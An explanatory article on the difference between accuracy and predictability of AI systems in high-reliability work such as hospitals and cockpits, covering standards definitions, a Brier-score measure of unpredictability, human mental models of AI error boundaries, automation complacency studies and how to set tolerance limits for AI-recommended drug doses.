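# Predictable AI in high-reliability work with people: setting, checking and keeping limits on output error

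## What predictability means and how it differs from accuracy

Artificial intelligence (AI) now advises or acts beside people in cockpits, hospital wards and control rooms, where one mistake can kill someone or shut down a plant. In such high-reliability work, a person usually makes the final decision. For example, a pilot accepts or overrides a suggested route, and a nurse reads a suggested dose before giving it. That person needs the system to be accurate, which means right or nearly right most of the time. They also need it to be predictable, so that they know beforehand what it will do, or at least when to doubt it. A system can be high in one of these qualities and low in the other.

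An imaginary program estimates a patient's weight from a camera above the bed, so that staff can work out a drug dose without moving the patient. A hospital that wants to buy it needs five terms.

- Accuracy is how close the outputs are to the correct value, or how often they are correct, over a stated set of cases. Here it could be the average gap between the estimate and the scales over 1,000 patients.
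- Consistency means giving the same result when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions.
- The tolerance limit is the largest output error that the hospital accepts. The hospital fixes it before use and states how often an error may exceed it, for example "within 10% of the true weight for at least 95% of patients".
- The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the makers intend the system and claim the limit: adults, lying flat, in ordinary ward lighting.
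- Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance what the system will output, or whether that output will be correct.

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual measure of accuracy for programs that sort cases into classes, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. It adds that this measure is useful when all the classes matter equally. They rarely do in a hospital, where missing a tumour does far more harm than raising a false alarm.

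### Repetition, outputs and errors

Predictability, as defined, can mean that someone can foresee a system's output or that someone can foresee its errors. People often confuse both with consistency, which means that the system repeats itself. Showing that a system has one of these three properties does not show that it has the others.

Suppose the weight program runs on a neural network with no random element, so the same picture always gives the same estimate. Even then, nobody can look at a new patient and work out what the network will estimate or whether it will be far off. Running the same picture again does not reveal the error, because an estimate that is 15 kg too high will be 15 kg too high every time.

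A system's outputs can be easy to predict even if the same input does not always produce the same output. A scheduling program that alternates new patients between two wards may place the same patient in a different ward on a second run. Any clerk who knows the last placement can still predict the next one, but cannot tell whether it is the right ward for that patient.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023) gives a sharper example, a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. The system is simple, and anyone can predict its next output. But predicting where it will be wrong requires knowing the correct label for each case, which is the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

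Errors can be predictable even when outputs are not. If a language model without access to a hospital's records is pressed for a patient's bed number, it may give a different number each time. Nobody can predict which number it will give, but anyone who knows it lacks access can predict that the number will probably be wrong. The failures of a system that always fails are perfectly predictable, so a buyer has to ask for accuracy as well as predictability.

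What people need to foresee depends on the job. A surgeon working next to a robotic arm needs to know where the arm will move. A pilot may want a route planner because it finds routes the pilot would not have thought of, and in that case it is more useful to foresee whether the route will be safe than what the route will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about a generated marketing speech, whose buyers want surprising words but also want to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and offend no one.

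### Definitions in standards and in military AI

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has separate clauses on AI reliability and AI predictability. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a collaboration page for the responsible working group (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3), reproduces the standard's definition of predictability as a "property of an AI system that enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The same page defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A system that does not work as its makers intended in fog is therefore unreliable in those conditions, but it is still predictable if people can correctly assume that it will fail.

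In the ISO/IEC standard, "prediction" means the primary output of an AI system, whether or not it concerns the future. Predictability is therefore what people can safely assume about that output, and it doesn't depend on how well the system forecasts.

The definition is incomplete as a requirement because it does not specify whose assumptions count, what information that person may use or how often the assumptions must come true. It also refers only to the output, so the classifier with a single label would fully satisfy it. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite the standard but write "outcome" where the definition has "output". Most of their argument depends on this change, because an outcome can be good or bad.

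Specialists sometimes confuse predictability with accuracy. Doyle and colleagues asked a panel of experts from engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence for their main concerns about trust in AI and its adoption, and sorted 248 concepts into 33 groups. In their entry on predictability, they link the term to what the system will do and distinguish it from reliability because failure can be predictable. But they then describe predictability as more a matter of how accurately the AI executes a task. A team that based its requirements on that description would repeat its accuracy test instead of testing predictability.

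Writers on military AI also divide unpredictability by its cause, into technical and operational. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the demand that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Unpredictability is technical when the system itself performs differently than it did in testing. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, links this to problems with data and warns of inevitable failures that no one can anticipate. Unpredictability is operational when it comes from the situation the system enters, which can happen even if the system has no faults. According to CCW GGE (2019), a working paper for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, every such weapon will be unpredictable to some degree because it interacts with its environment, though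 limits on the task, time, area and surroundings might reduce this somewhat.

The ISO/IEC definition concerns people's assumptions, while the military division distinguishes the reasons an assumption turns out false, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a hospital delivery robot misreads a new type of floor marking, its makers need better data and more tests. If it reads everything correctly but its path depends on who is in the corridor, more tests of its vision will not help, and the hospital would do better to narrow the operating domain, for example to certain corridors at night.

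### Unpredictability as a number

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* supplies a measurable quantity, which neither the standard nor the military division does. It separates the system's own task from the task of predicting the validity of the result. The system's own task, such as driving a car or estimating a weight, is called the base problem. Validity stands for any measure of how good the result is, such as correctness or safety. The prediction can come from a person, from the system itself through its stated confidence, or from a separate model trained on past successes and failures.

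The definition then takes four steps. Fix the mix of cases, systems and users of interest. Fix a family of predictors that stay within some budget of time, data and computing power. Let each predictor state, for every case, a probability that the result will be valid, and score the statement against what happens. The unpredictability is the average score of the best predictor in the family, where a lower score is better. In the simplest version, for a system without memory of earlier cases:

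$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\; v\big) \right]$$

Here $i$ is the case, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. $V$ is the validity before anyone knows it, and $v$ is the validity observed later. $\hat{p}$ is the predictor, $\mathcal{F}_b$ the family of predictors within budget $b$, and $S$ the scoring rule. The rule must be proper, meaning that a predictor gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

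Suppose a system succeeds at random 70% of the time. The best possible predictor assigns a 0.7 probability of success every time, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of computing power can lower. The score is 0 for a system that always succeeds, since the predictor can assign a probability of 1 each time, and it is also 0 for a system that always fails. This is why the paper treats expected validity and unpredictability as two goals to balance, instead of only minimising unpredictability.

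At a hospital bedside, the most important part of the definition is the predictor's budget. If a system always gives the same result for the same input, and that result is always either valid or invalid, a predictor with an unlimited budget could foresee every failure, and the unpredictability would be zero. A nurse with ten seconds has a very small budget. The same system can be highly predictable for a laboratory but hardly predictable for the person who has to act on its output, so anyone who claims that a system is predictable should say for whom.

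The paper uses the same quantities to define a validity envelope, which is the largest part of the mix of cases in which expected validity is at least some level $\omega$ and the predictor's average loss is at most some level $\sigma$. Inside the envelope, the system is good enough, and someone can predict well enough in advance how good it will be. One can estimate the envelope from data, and it may turn out smaller than the operating domain that the makers claim in writing. A system that fails in many conditions can still be useful if its users know the envelope and pass the remaining cases to a person. Since $\omega$ applies to the average over the region, a region that meets it may still contain some failures, so a cautious buyer will also want a limit for the worst part of the region.

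### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, but they differ in how their successes and failures are distributed across journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is.

A logistic function of windingness alone, which converts that feature into a probability of success, fits car A's performance quite well. Fogginess alone works the same way for car B. Cars C and D are fairly predictable from both features together, but look unpredictable to anyone who checks only one. Simple functions of this kind do not work for cars E and F, whose performance may follow a more complicated pattern or none. The paper concludes that, all else being equal, A and B are the better cars.

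In a simplified version of the example, every journey either succeeds or fails. Car A succeeds on every road below a certain windingness, which covers 62.5% of journeys, and fails on all the others. Car F fails at random on 37.5% of journeys of every kind. Both cars therefore have the same average success rate, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. A passenger who can see the map predicts car A perfectly, with a Brier score of 0. For car F, the best prediction is a 0.625 chance of success every time, which gives a score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Passengers who insist on certain success can use car A for the 62.5% of journeys inside its envelope and avoid the rest. Car F has no such envelope, because the risk is the same on every road.

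### Why a limit on average error leaves single errors unforeseen

An average can hide very large errors. If the hospital required only that the weight program be off by no more than 4% on average, nine perfect estimates and one that is 40% off would meet the requirement. The tolerance limit given earlier is stricter because it restricts how often large errors may occur. It still allows about fifty in every thousand patients to receive an estimate that is more than 10% off, and nobody can tell from the limit which patients those will be. If nearly all of them are under thick blankets, nurses can learn to use the scales for such patients. If the fifty have nothing visible in common, the nurses can only check everyone or accept the risk.

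The Brier score makes this exact. Let $a$ be the overall share of successes, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of success given the features $x$ that a predictor can see. The lowest score within reach is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)(1-p(x))\big] = a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}\big(p(x)\big)$$

Average accuracy $a$ determines only $a(1-a)$, the score of someone who knows just the average. The more the chance of success varies between recognisable kinds of case, the more a better-informed predictor can improve on that score. In the simplified example, the variance is 0.234 for car A and zero for car F.

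Results from a competition show the same effect, but smaller. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that Burnell and colleagues compared five ways to predict whether a software agent would succeed at a given navigation task in the Animal-AI Olympics. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453 (lower is better). Using the average success rate of all agents gave 0.248, and using each agent's own average gave 0.176. A model that also used three features of the task (the size of the reward, its distance and its vertical position) reached 0.154, and one with all the features reached 0.148. An agent's own average was therefore useful, and adding the three features lowered the score by only about an eighth. But the average gives the same probability for every task, so it cannot show which tasks the agent is more likely to fail. The more accurate of two agents in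 the competition was also the less predictable, as "Sparklemotion" succeeded more often than "Juohmaru" but its successes were much harder to predict.

A highly accurate system can still make unpredictable errors, and its high accuracy can make the Brier score misleading as a measure of predictability. Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases and its errors follow no visible pattern. A predictor that always gives the system a 0.99 chance of being right has a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent, but it identifies none of the errors in advance. Those errors matter most in high-reliability work, so besides the overall score, a buyer should ask what share of the errors someone could have flagged beforehand and how many correct outputs that person would also have doubted.

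## Why people need to foresee an AI's errors

A nurse has to decide whether to accept each estimate from the bedside weight program. If she checked every estimate by putting the patient on the scales, the hospital would gain nothing from the camera. So she accepts some and rejects others without knowing which are wrong. She bases these decisions on a mental model, her working idea of what the program does and when it fails. For example, she may expect it to read too high when the patient lies under a thick blanket.

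Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe this kind of work as a repeating cycle. A case arrives, the AI recommends an action, the person accepts or overrides it, and the result comes back as a gain or a loss. Their central term is the error boundary, the line between the inputs that the AI handles correctly and those on which it errs. They write the boundary $f$ and the person's mental model $m$ as functions that return true or false:

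$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\} \qquad\qquad m : x' \to \{T, F\}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h(x)$ is the AI's output, and $f$ is true when that output is correct. The person uses their mental model to judge whether the output is correct from $x'$, the features they can see, which may differ from the ones the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips doses, which the electronic record doesn't show, while the AI may have the most recent test results.

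Where $m$ and $f$ disagree, the person either accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one. Feedback corrects the mental model over time, but only if the person receives it. A nurse who gives a dose 12% too high may never learn of the error, and would then keep trusting the program in the same conditions.

### The assembly-line game

To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues used a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and the player says whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "Compute" button, which gives the right answer but pays nothing. Accepting Marvin's answer earns 4 cents when it is right and loses 16 cents when it is wrong. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only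 by learning when Marvin is wrong.

For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying.

The value of a good mental model is easy to calculate from the payoffs. Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects. It is wrong about the 20 small circles, ten red and ten blue, and right about the other 80 objects, which include 20 small objects of other shapes.

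| What the worker does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Computes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides only small red circles | 80 | 10 | 160 |
| Overrides all small objects | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| Overrides all small circles | 80 | 0 | 320 |

A worker who always accepts Marvin's answers earns nothing, and so does a worker who never uses Marvin. A worker who knows the error boundary earns $3.20 with Marvin at the same accuracy. The third and fourth rows show incomplete mental models, one too narrow and one too broad. The narrow one costs the worker more, because accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as accepting a right one gains.

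Bansal and colleagues traced one worker through a game in which the AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. After an early loss, she began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and losing money. She learned about the blue ones, then made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to act as if colour made no difference. On average, workers' earnings also moved closer to the best possible over the course of the game.

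The shape of the error boundary affected workers' scores. Workers scored higher when one combination of two features described all the errors (red and square, say) than when there were two such combinations (red and square, or small and circular). Scores generally fell as the objects gained visible features, since each extra feature adds possible explanations for an error. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when the error rule named more of them, which the paper attributes to the errors becoming more specific. A short rule therefore doesn't help if it covers a large share of the cases.

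The researchers also made the boundary noisy. In the clean version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and no others. In two noisier versions, it failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and still no others. Workers found these versions harder, but the share who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%. In the last version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50%.

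The payoffs help explain that last result. Outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answer was still the best choice, but the average gain was only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Workers who did everything right lost 16 cents on about one in seven of those objects, and each loss looked like evidence that they had made a mistake. When errors are scattered among cases where people have learned to trust the AI, they damage people's mental model of it as well as lowering their score.

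The experiment is limited evidence about hospitals or cockpits because its objects had a few clear features, the feedback was immediate, and Compute was always right. Discarding the lowest quarter of scores also removed people who may have tried and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well the average user would do.

### Telling people where the AI fails

The workers learned by losing money. A hospital can't let nurses learn by harming patients, but it could tell them which kinds of case the AI does badly on. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements of this kind, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", which they call behaviour descriptions. A behaviour description reports how the system usually performs on similar cases, whereas an explanation is meant to show why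 the system produced a particular output.

The study had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers together with the descriptions. Everyone who saw the AI's answers was told that it was 90% accurate. Each person labelled 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other, for an overall accuracy of 73%. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items in the weak groups.

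On reviews, people with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by 6 to 22 percentage points (at 95% confidence), and on birds by 0 to 16 points. The difference on satellite images was not significant, perhaps because people already scored about 90% unaided. The descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy above that of the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks.

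Descriptions of the AI's weak spots helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed that disadvantage. On the other items, people in all three tasks tended to rely more on the AI when they also had the descriptions, which helped because the AI was right on 95% of those items.

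In the review task, warning people with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses did not significantly improve their accuracy in the two weak groups. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knows that the AI is wrong also knows the right answer. Participants could have followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers in both weak groups, which would have given 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. They averaged less than the AI's own 73% in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning should therefore come with an instruction, such as "use the scales".

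Other attempts at teaching have had similar trouble. *Teaching People LLM’s Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that group the inputs on which a large language model fails, describe each group automatically and teach users the descriptions. It reports that these methods have not fully succeeded in reducing overreliance. Explanations of single outputs may help even less. In a study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, nurses rated their concern for patients from 0 to 10, and the explanations had very little influence on their ratings.

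A person also needs to see the features that separate the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from an AI. The study had two phases, each with 90 people in six groups. The AI was always right about the flight path in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second, where it failed under one condition that participants weren't told about. Some groups saw the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry before the proposed path, while others went straight to the path. Seeing the context first improved people's judgements, both before and after they received the AI's advice, and helped them discern the error boundary. The groups were small, with about 15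 people making ten decisions each, but the result fits the definition of a mental model given above. If a system fails in dust storms, for example, an operator whose screen doesn't show the weather cannot learn this.

### When errors do not follow human difficulty

People without instructions often run their own tests. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that some users tested an AI partner on seemingly obvious moves to find out how far they could rely on it later. The study recommends giving users low-risk chances to do this. Such a test works well if a system that does badly on easy cases also does badly on hard ones, as a human beginner would. But generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, often fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find hard.

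*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this uneven ability, known as the "jagged frontier", makes people rely on a tool less. The 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

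More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing failures on hard ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.161). However, in an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

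The bids also varied less than the error rates. For someone who cares only about the expected payoff, success rates of 90%, 70% and 50% would justify bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents, a range of 20 cents. The observed average bids covered a range of 6 cents. Self-doubt may explain part of the gap, since participants had to write their own instructions to the tool.

Anthis and colleagues explain the missing effect by distinguishing whether an error pattern matches what people expected from how clearly they can see it. A calculator is very unlike a person, since it excels at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but its limits are so plain that people use it without hesitation. Both patterns in the experiment depended on the complexity of the diagram, so they may both have been equally easy to see. That would be consistent with the assembly-line game, where people could learn a strange but clean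 rule. However, the average bid can't show whether this is right, because a participant who had learned the pattern should bid high on some diagrams and low on others, and an average hides this.

Few studies have compared error patterns directly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published online on July 30 in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, also notes this gap. It starts from the position that a team's performance depends on both the AI's overall accuracy and the person's ability to detect errors and understand how the system behaves.

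### Mutual predictability in joint work

In an accept-or-override decision, the AI acts first and the person second. In much high-reliability work, both act at once, and each must be able to predict what the other will do next, even if neither makes a mistake. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues) lists mutual predictability as one of the things effective coordination depends on. A longer companion chapter, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), uses the word "interpredictability" and applies it to the participants' attitudes as well as their actions.

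"Mutual" predictability means that the system must also be able to anticipate what the person will do. Suppose an automated pump lowers a patient's dose of blood pressure medication while a nurse, responding to the same reading, lowers it by hand. Each adjustment is correct on its own, but together they lower the dose too far. To avoid this, the nurse needs to foresee the pump's action, and the pump's software needs some way to anticipate hers. An error boundary would not help, because neither adjustment is an error on its own.

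Klein and colleagues offer a theory of coordination, but there is still little experimental support for applying it to AI. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reports that human teams do better when their members have similar mental models of the task and the team, but that it is still unclear how such models form between people and AI. However, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) found in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* that incompatible models between two agents in a team of three made their joint work worse.

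### Steady success and complacency

An older experiment on cockpit automation found that people did worse when the automation performed at a constant level, the opposite of what one would expect if foreseeing an AI's behaviour helps people. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the instruments for malfunctions. For some people the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, and for others the share alternated every ten minutes between low and high. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. The "complacency" in the title means that people stop watching closely because they assume, without good reason,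 that all is well.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already described an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, which left the person to find the other two or seven. When the routine missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on. All the participants knew that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

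People whose routine alternated in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine had constant reliability kept catching a low share. This second group's detection rate did not differ significantly whether the routine missed two malfunctions per block or seven. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the routine off, and the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

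The failure rate stayed constant in these experiments, but nobody could tell which malfunction the routine would miss next, so its individual errors were as unpredictable as those of the imaginary car F. The assembly-line workers with a clean error boundary, by contrast, could learn to foresee each error. The two findings are therefore compatible. People can use an error boundary to work out where to look for errors, but a steady success rate doesn't help them do this and, over time, gives them less reason to look at all.

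Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a machine when they first use it, and that repetition then strengthens it. Competing tasks also seem to matter. In the 1993 study, when watching the instruments was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability had no effect. A nurse with one patient and one screen is less likely to become complacent than a nurse with six patients.

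It is uncertain how far this applies to modern systems. The 1992 comparison had 12 people in each group, and its better automated routine missed one malfunction in eight. The researchers thought complacency could still limit people's performance after a total failure of automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test such a system. More recently, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) described a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players could silence an AI teammate that was losing them points. When teams silenced one, they did so later than the best moment 73% of the time, which suggests that people are slow to withdraw trust even when every error is public and loses them points.

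Designers should not vary an AI's reliability to keep users alert, because the extra errors would do harm. Instead, the finding is a reason to be careful with lists of known weaknesses. Participants in Cabrera's study relied more on the AI wherever no warning appeared. A hospital that warns nurses about thick blankets should expect them to check less when there is no blanket, so it needs good evidence that errors are rare there.

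### When foresight is worth more than accuracy

Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if people can learn its errors more easily. Under their payoffs, a worker can earn more even with a much less accurate AI. Suppose a second AI is right about 95 of the 100 objects and its five errors follow no pattern. A worker does best by accepting everything, which earns 95 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 300 cents. The first AI is right about only 80 objects, but a worker who knows its error boundary earns 320 cents. The second AI would have to be right more than 96% of the time for the worker to earn more with it.

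To put this generally, let $g$ be the gain from accepting a right answer, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong one and $a$ the accuracy. The average result per case is then

$$\text{accepting everything: } ga - L(1-a) \qquad\qquad \text{knowing the error boundary: } ga$$

For a worker who would otherwise accept every answer, perfect foresight of the AI's errors is worth $L(1-a)$ per answer, where $L$ is the cost of an error and $a$ is the AI's accuracy. This value shrinks as accuracy rises and grows with the cost of an error. In high-reliability work, errors can easily cost enough to outweigh high accuracy. If a wrong answer cost 1,600 cents instead of 16, a worker who accepted everything from an AI that was right 99 times in 100 would lose 1,204 cents per 100 answers. The worker should never use that AI without foresight, but would earn 396 cents by using it with perfect foresight.

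These figures assume that the worker knows the boundary perfectly and that pressing Compute is free. If each press cost more than 1 cent, the 95% system would earn more than the 80% system, because the worker with the less accurate AI has to press the button 20 times. In a hospital, the fallback is a nurse fetching the scales, so an AI with a clear error boundary is not worth using if too many patients fall on the side where it errs.

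Foresight is also worth less when answers are easy to check. Suppose a worker could check any answer from the 80% system for a tenth of a cent. Checking all 100 would cost 10 cents and leave 310 cents, so knowing the boundary would add almost nothing. If each check cost 3 cents, checking them all would leave only 20 cents. Foresight therefore helps a doctor who would have to order another scan to check an answer more than a pilot who can see at a glance that a suggested route crosses a storm.

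Even if human review is inexpensive, it does not replace foreseeing an AI's errors when it misses most of them. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead AI agent and several subordinate agents on three X-ray experiments. The person detected 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. If a free check in the assembly-line game caught only 12% of Marvin's errors, a worker who relied on it would earn 38 cents out of a possible 320.

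Sometimes a person has to decide whether to rely on an AI before there is any output to check. Gor and colleagues studied a tournament with 23 players and 16 AI agents, in which players made some decisions before seeing an AI's output and others after. In one part, an AI could answer by itself unless its team had silenced it beforehand. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing agents than they would have by leaving them active. The teams captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought.

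In the other part, the players gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestions and chose a final answer. They missed a helpful suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, and a wrong one misled them in 1.7%. These rates are low, but the players were experts who could often judge an answer on sight. The AI's stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding who was right when the players and the AI disagreed. When one AI teammate agreed with the players' wrong answer, the rate of missed helpful suggestions rose to 64.5%.

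Under full automation, nobody accepts or overrides single outputs, so the operator's mental model no longer affects the result. With the original payoffs, the 95% system then earns 300 cents and the 80% system earns nothing, however neat its error boundary is. But someone still decides which cases the system receives. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* gives the example of a radiologist who knows which conditions an AI reads well and can hand those over with confidence. An engineer who knows that Marvin fails on small circles can likewise send every small circle to the Compute step automatically, and the 80% system then earns its full 320 cents without anyone watching it.

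## Setting the limit

Suppose a program recommends drug doses and a nurse checks each one before giving the drug. The hospital that buys the program might write its tolerance limit like this:

> On adult wards, for patients with a recorded weight and a kidney test from the past day, no more than one recommended dose in 10,000 may differ by more than 10% from the dose that a panel of pharmacists agrees on. The supplier must show this with 95% confidence. The same limit applies separately to patients with poor kidney function.

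People can set a limit on how often errors may occur only after they have agreed on what an error is and which patients to count.

### What counts as an error

The team starts by naming the output, which here is the dose in milligrams shown on the nurse's screen after any rounding. If the program also recommends how often to give the drug, that is a separate output and needs its own limit. The team must also decide how to count cases in which the program gives no answer, because otherwise a program that gives no answer in every hard case will easily meet its limit.

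The next step is to set the reference, the value against which someone judges the output. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), a quality model for AI systems, defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system "provides the correct results with the needed degree of precision". It treats a certain error rate as normal for machine learning and therefore calls for careful measurement. But a general standard can't specify the correct dose for a particular patient.

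Pharmacists may not agree on the correct dose. Suppose two of them, working separately, differ by more than 10% on one patient in 50. That is 200 times the error rate the limit allows the AI, so a test could not separate the AI's errors from theirs. A panel could agree on each test dose, or approve a range of doses and count anything inside it as correct. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) similarly defines accuracy as the probability of an "acceptable" response, because some systems, such as image generators, have no single correct output.

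The dose the nurse finally gave is a poor reference for measuring the AI's error, because she had already seen its recommendation. If she accepts a wrong dose, it is counted as agreement with the AI rather than as an error.

The error measure turns the gap between output and reference into a number. A relative measure suits doses better than one in milligrams, since an extra 5 mg is trivial for one drug and fatal for another. With $d$ as the recommended dose and $r$ as the reference dose:

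$$e = \frac{d - r}{r}$$

A dose is out of limit when $e$ is above 0.10 or below −0.10. A positive value is an overdose.

Measuring how often the AI's dose matches what doctors prescribed in the past can mislead, though teams are often tempted to do it because it is easier. If doctors used to underdose elderly patients, an AI that corrects the habit will score worse than one that copies it. The 10% limit is itself a proxy for harm. For a drug with a wide safety margin, 10% too much may have no effect, so a hospital may need different limits for different classes of drug.

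### Where the limit applies

An error rate always belongs to a particular mix of cases. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows why with a simple definition. Because a trained model that no longer learns repeats its errors, its failure rate depends on how often the inputs on which it errs turn up:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

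Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model $f$ errs on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is the chance that $x$ comes up.

Suppose the dose program errs for every patient who takes a certain antibiotic and for no one else. Its error rate would be half the limit of one in 10,000 on a ward where one recommendation in 20,000 is for such a patient, but 20 times the limit on a ward where one in 500 is. The operating domain should therefore describe the expected mix of patients as well as which patients are included and excluded. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for.

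Checking that a written domain matches real conditions is hard, and Larwood and colleagues call it an open research question. They suggest extending the domain a safe margin beyond the conditions the makers expect, or warning users when the system nears the edge of the domain, though they note that the edge can be hard to detect.

A team can also cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by defining the program's domain after seeing the errors. Suppose a test of 60,000 doses finds 12 out of limit, or one in 5,000, so the program fails. Eight of the 12 came from the 2,000 doses for dialysis patients. Without those patients, the program has four errors in 58,000 doses, or one in 14,500, and appears to pass. Excluding dialysis patients may be sensible, but the old test can't support the new claim, because a team that chooses exclusions after seeing the errors can remove almost any set of them. The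 team needs to test the narrower domain on new cases and have a way to keep the program from being used for dialysis patients in daily work.

### How large, how often and how surely

A limit that allows no more than one dose in 10,000 to be off by more than 10% doesn't restrict how large those errors can be. A dose that is 11% too high and one that is ten times too high each count as one error. The hospital can add an outer limit, such as allowing no more than one dose in a million to be off by more than 50%, or add a simple software rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

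The unit of exposure is what the error rate is counted over, such as doses, patients or hours. If each patient receives 40 doses during a stay, an error rate of one in 10,000 doses means that up to one patient in 250 receives an out-of-limit dose. The true share may be smaller, because a program that gets a patient's dose wrong today will probably make the same error tomorrow. The errors would then fall on fewer patients, each of whom would receive several wrong doses in a row. For a drug that builds up in the body, this is worse than the same number of errors spread across more patients.

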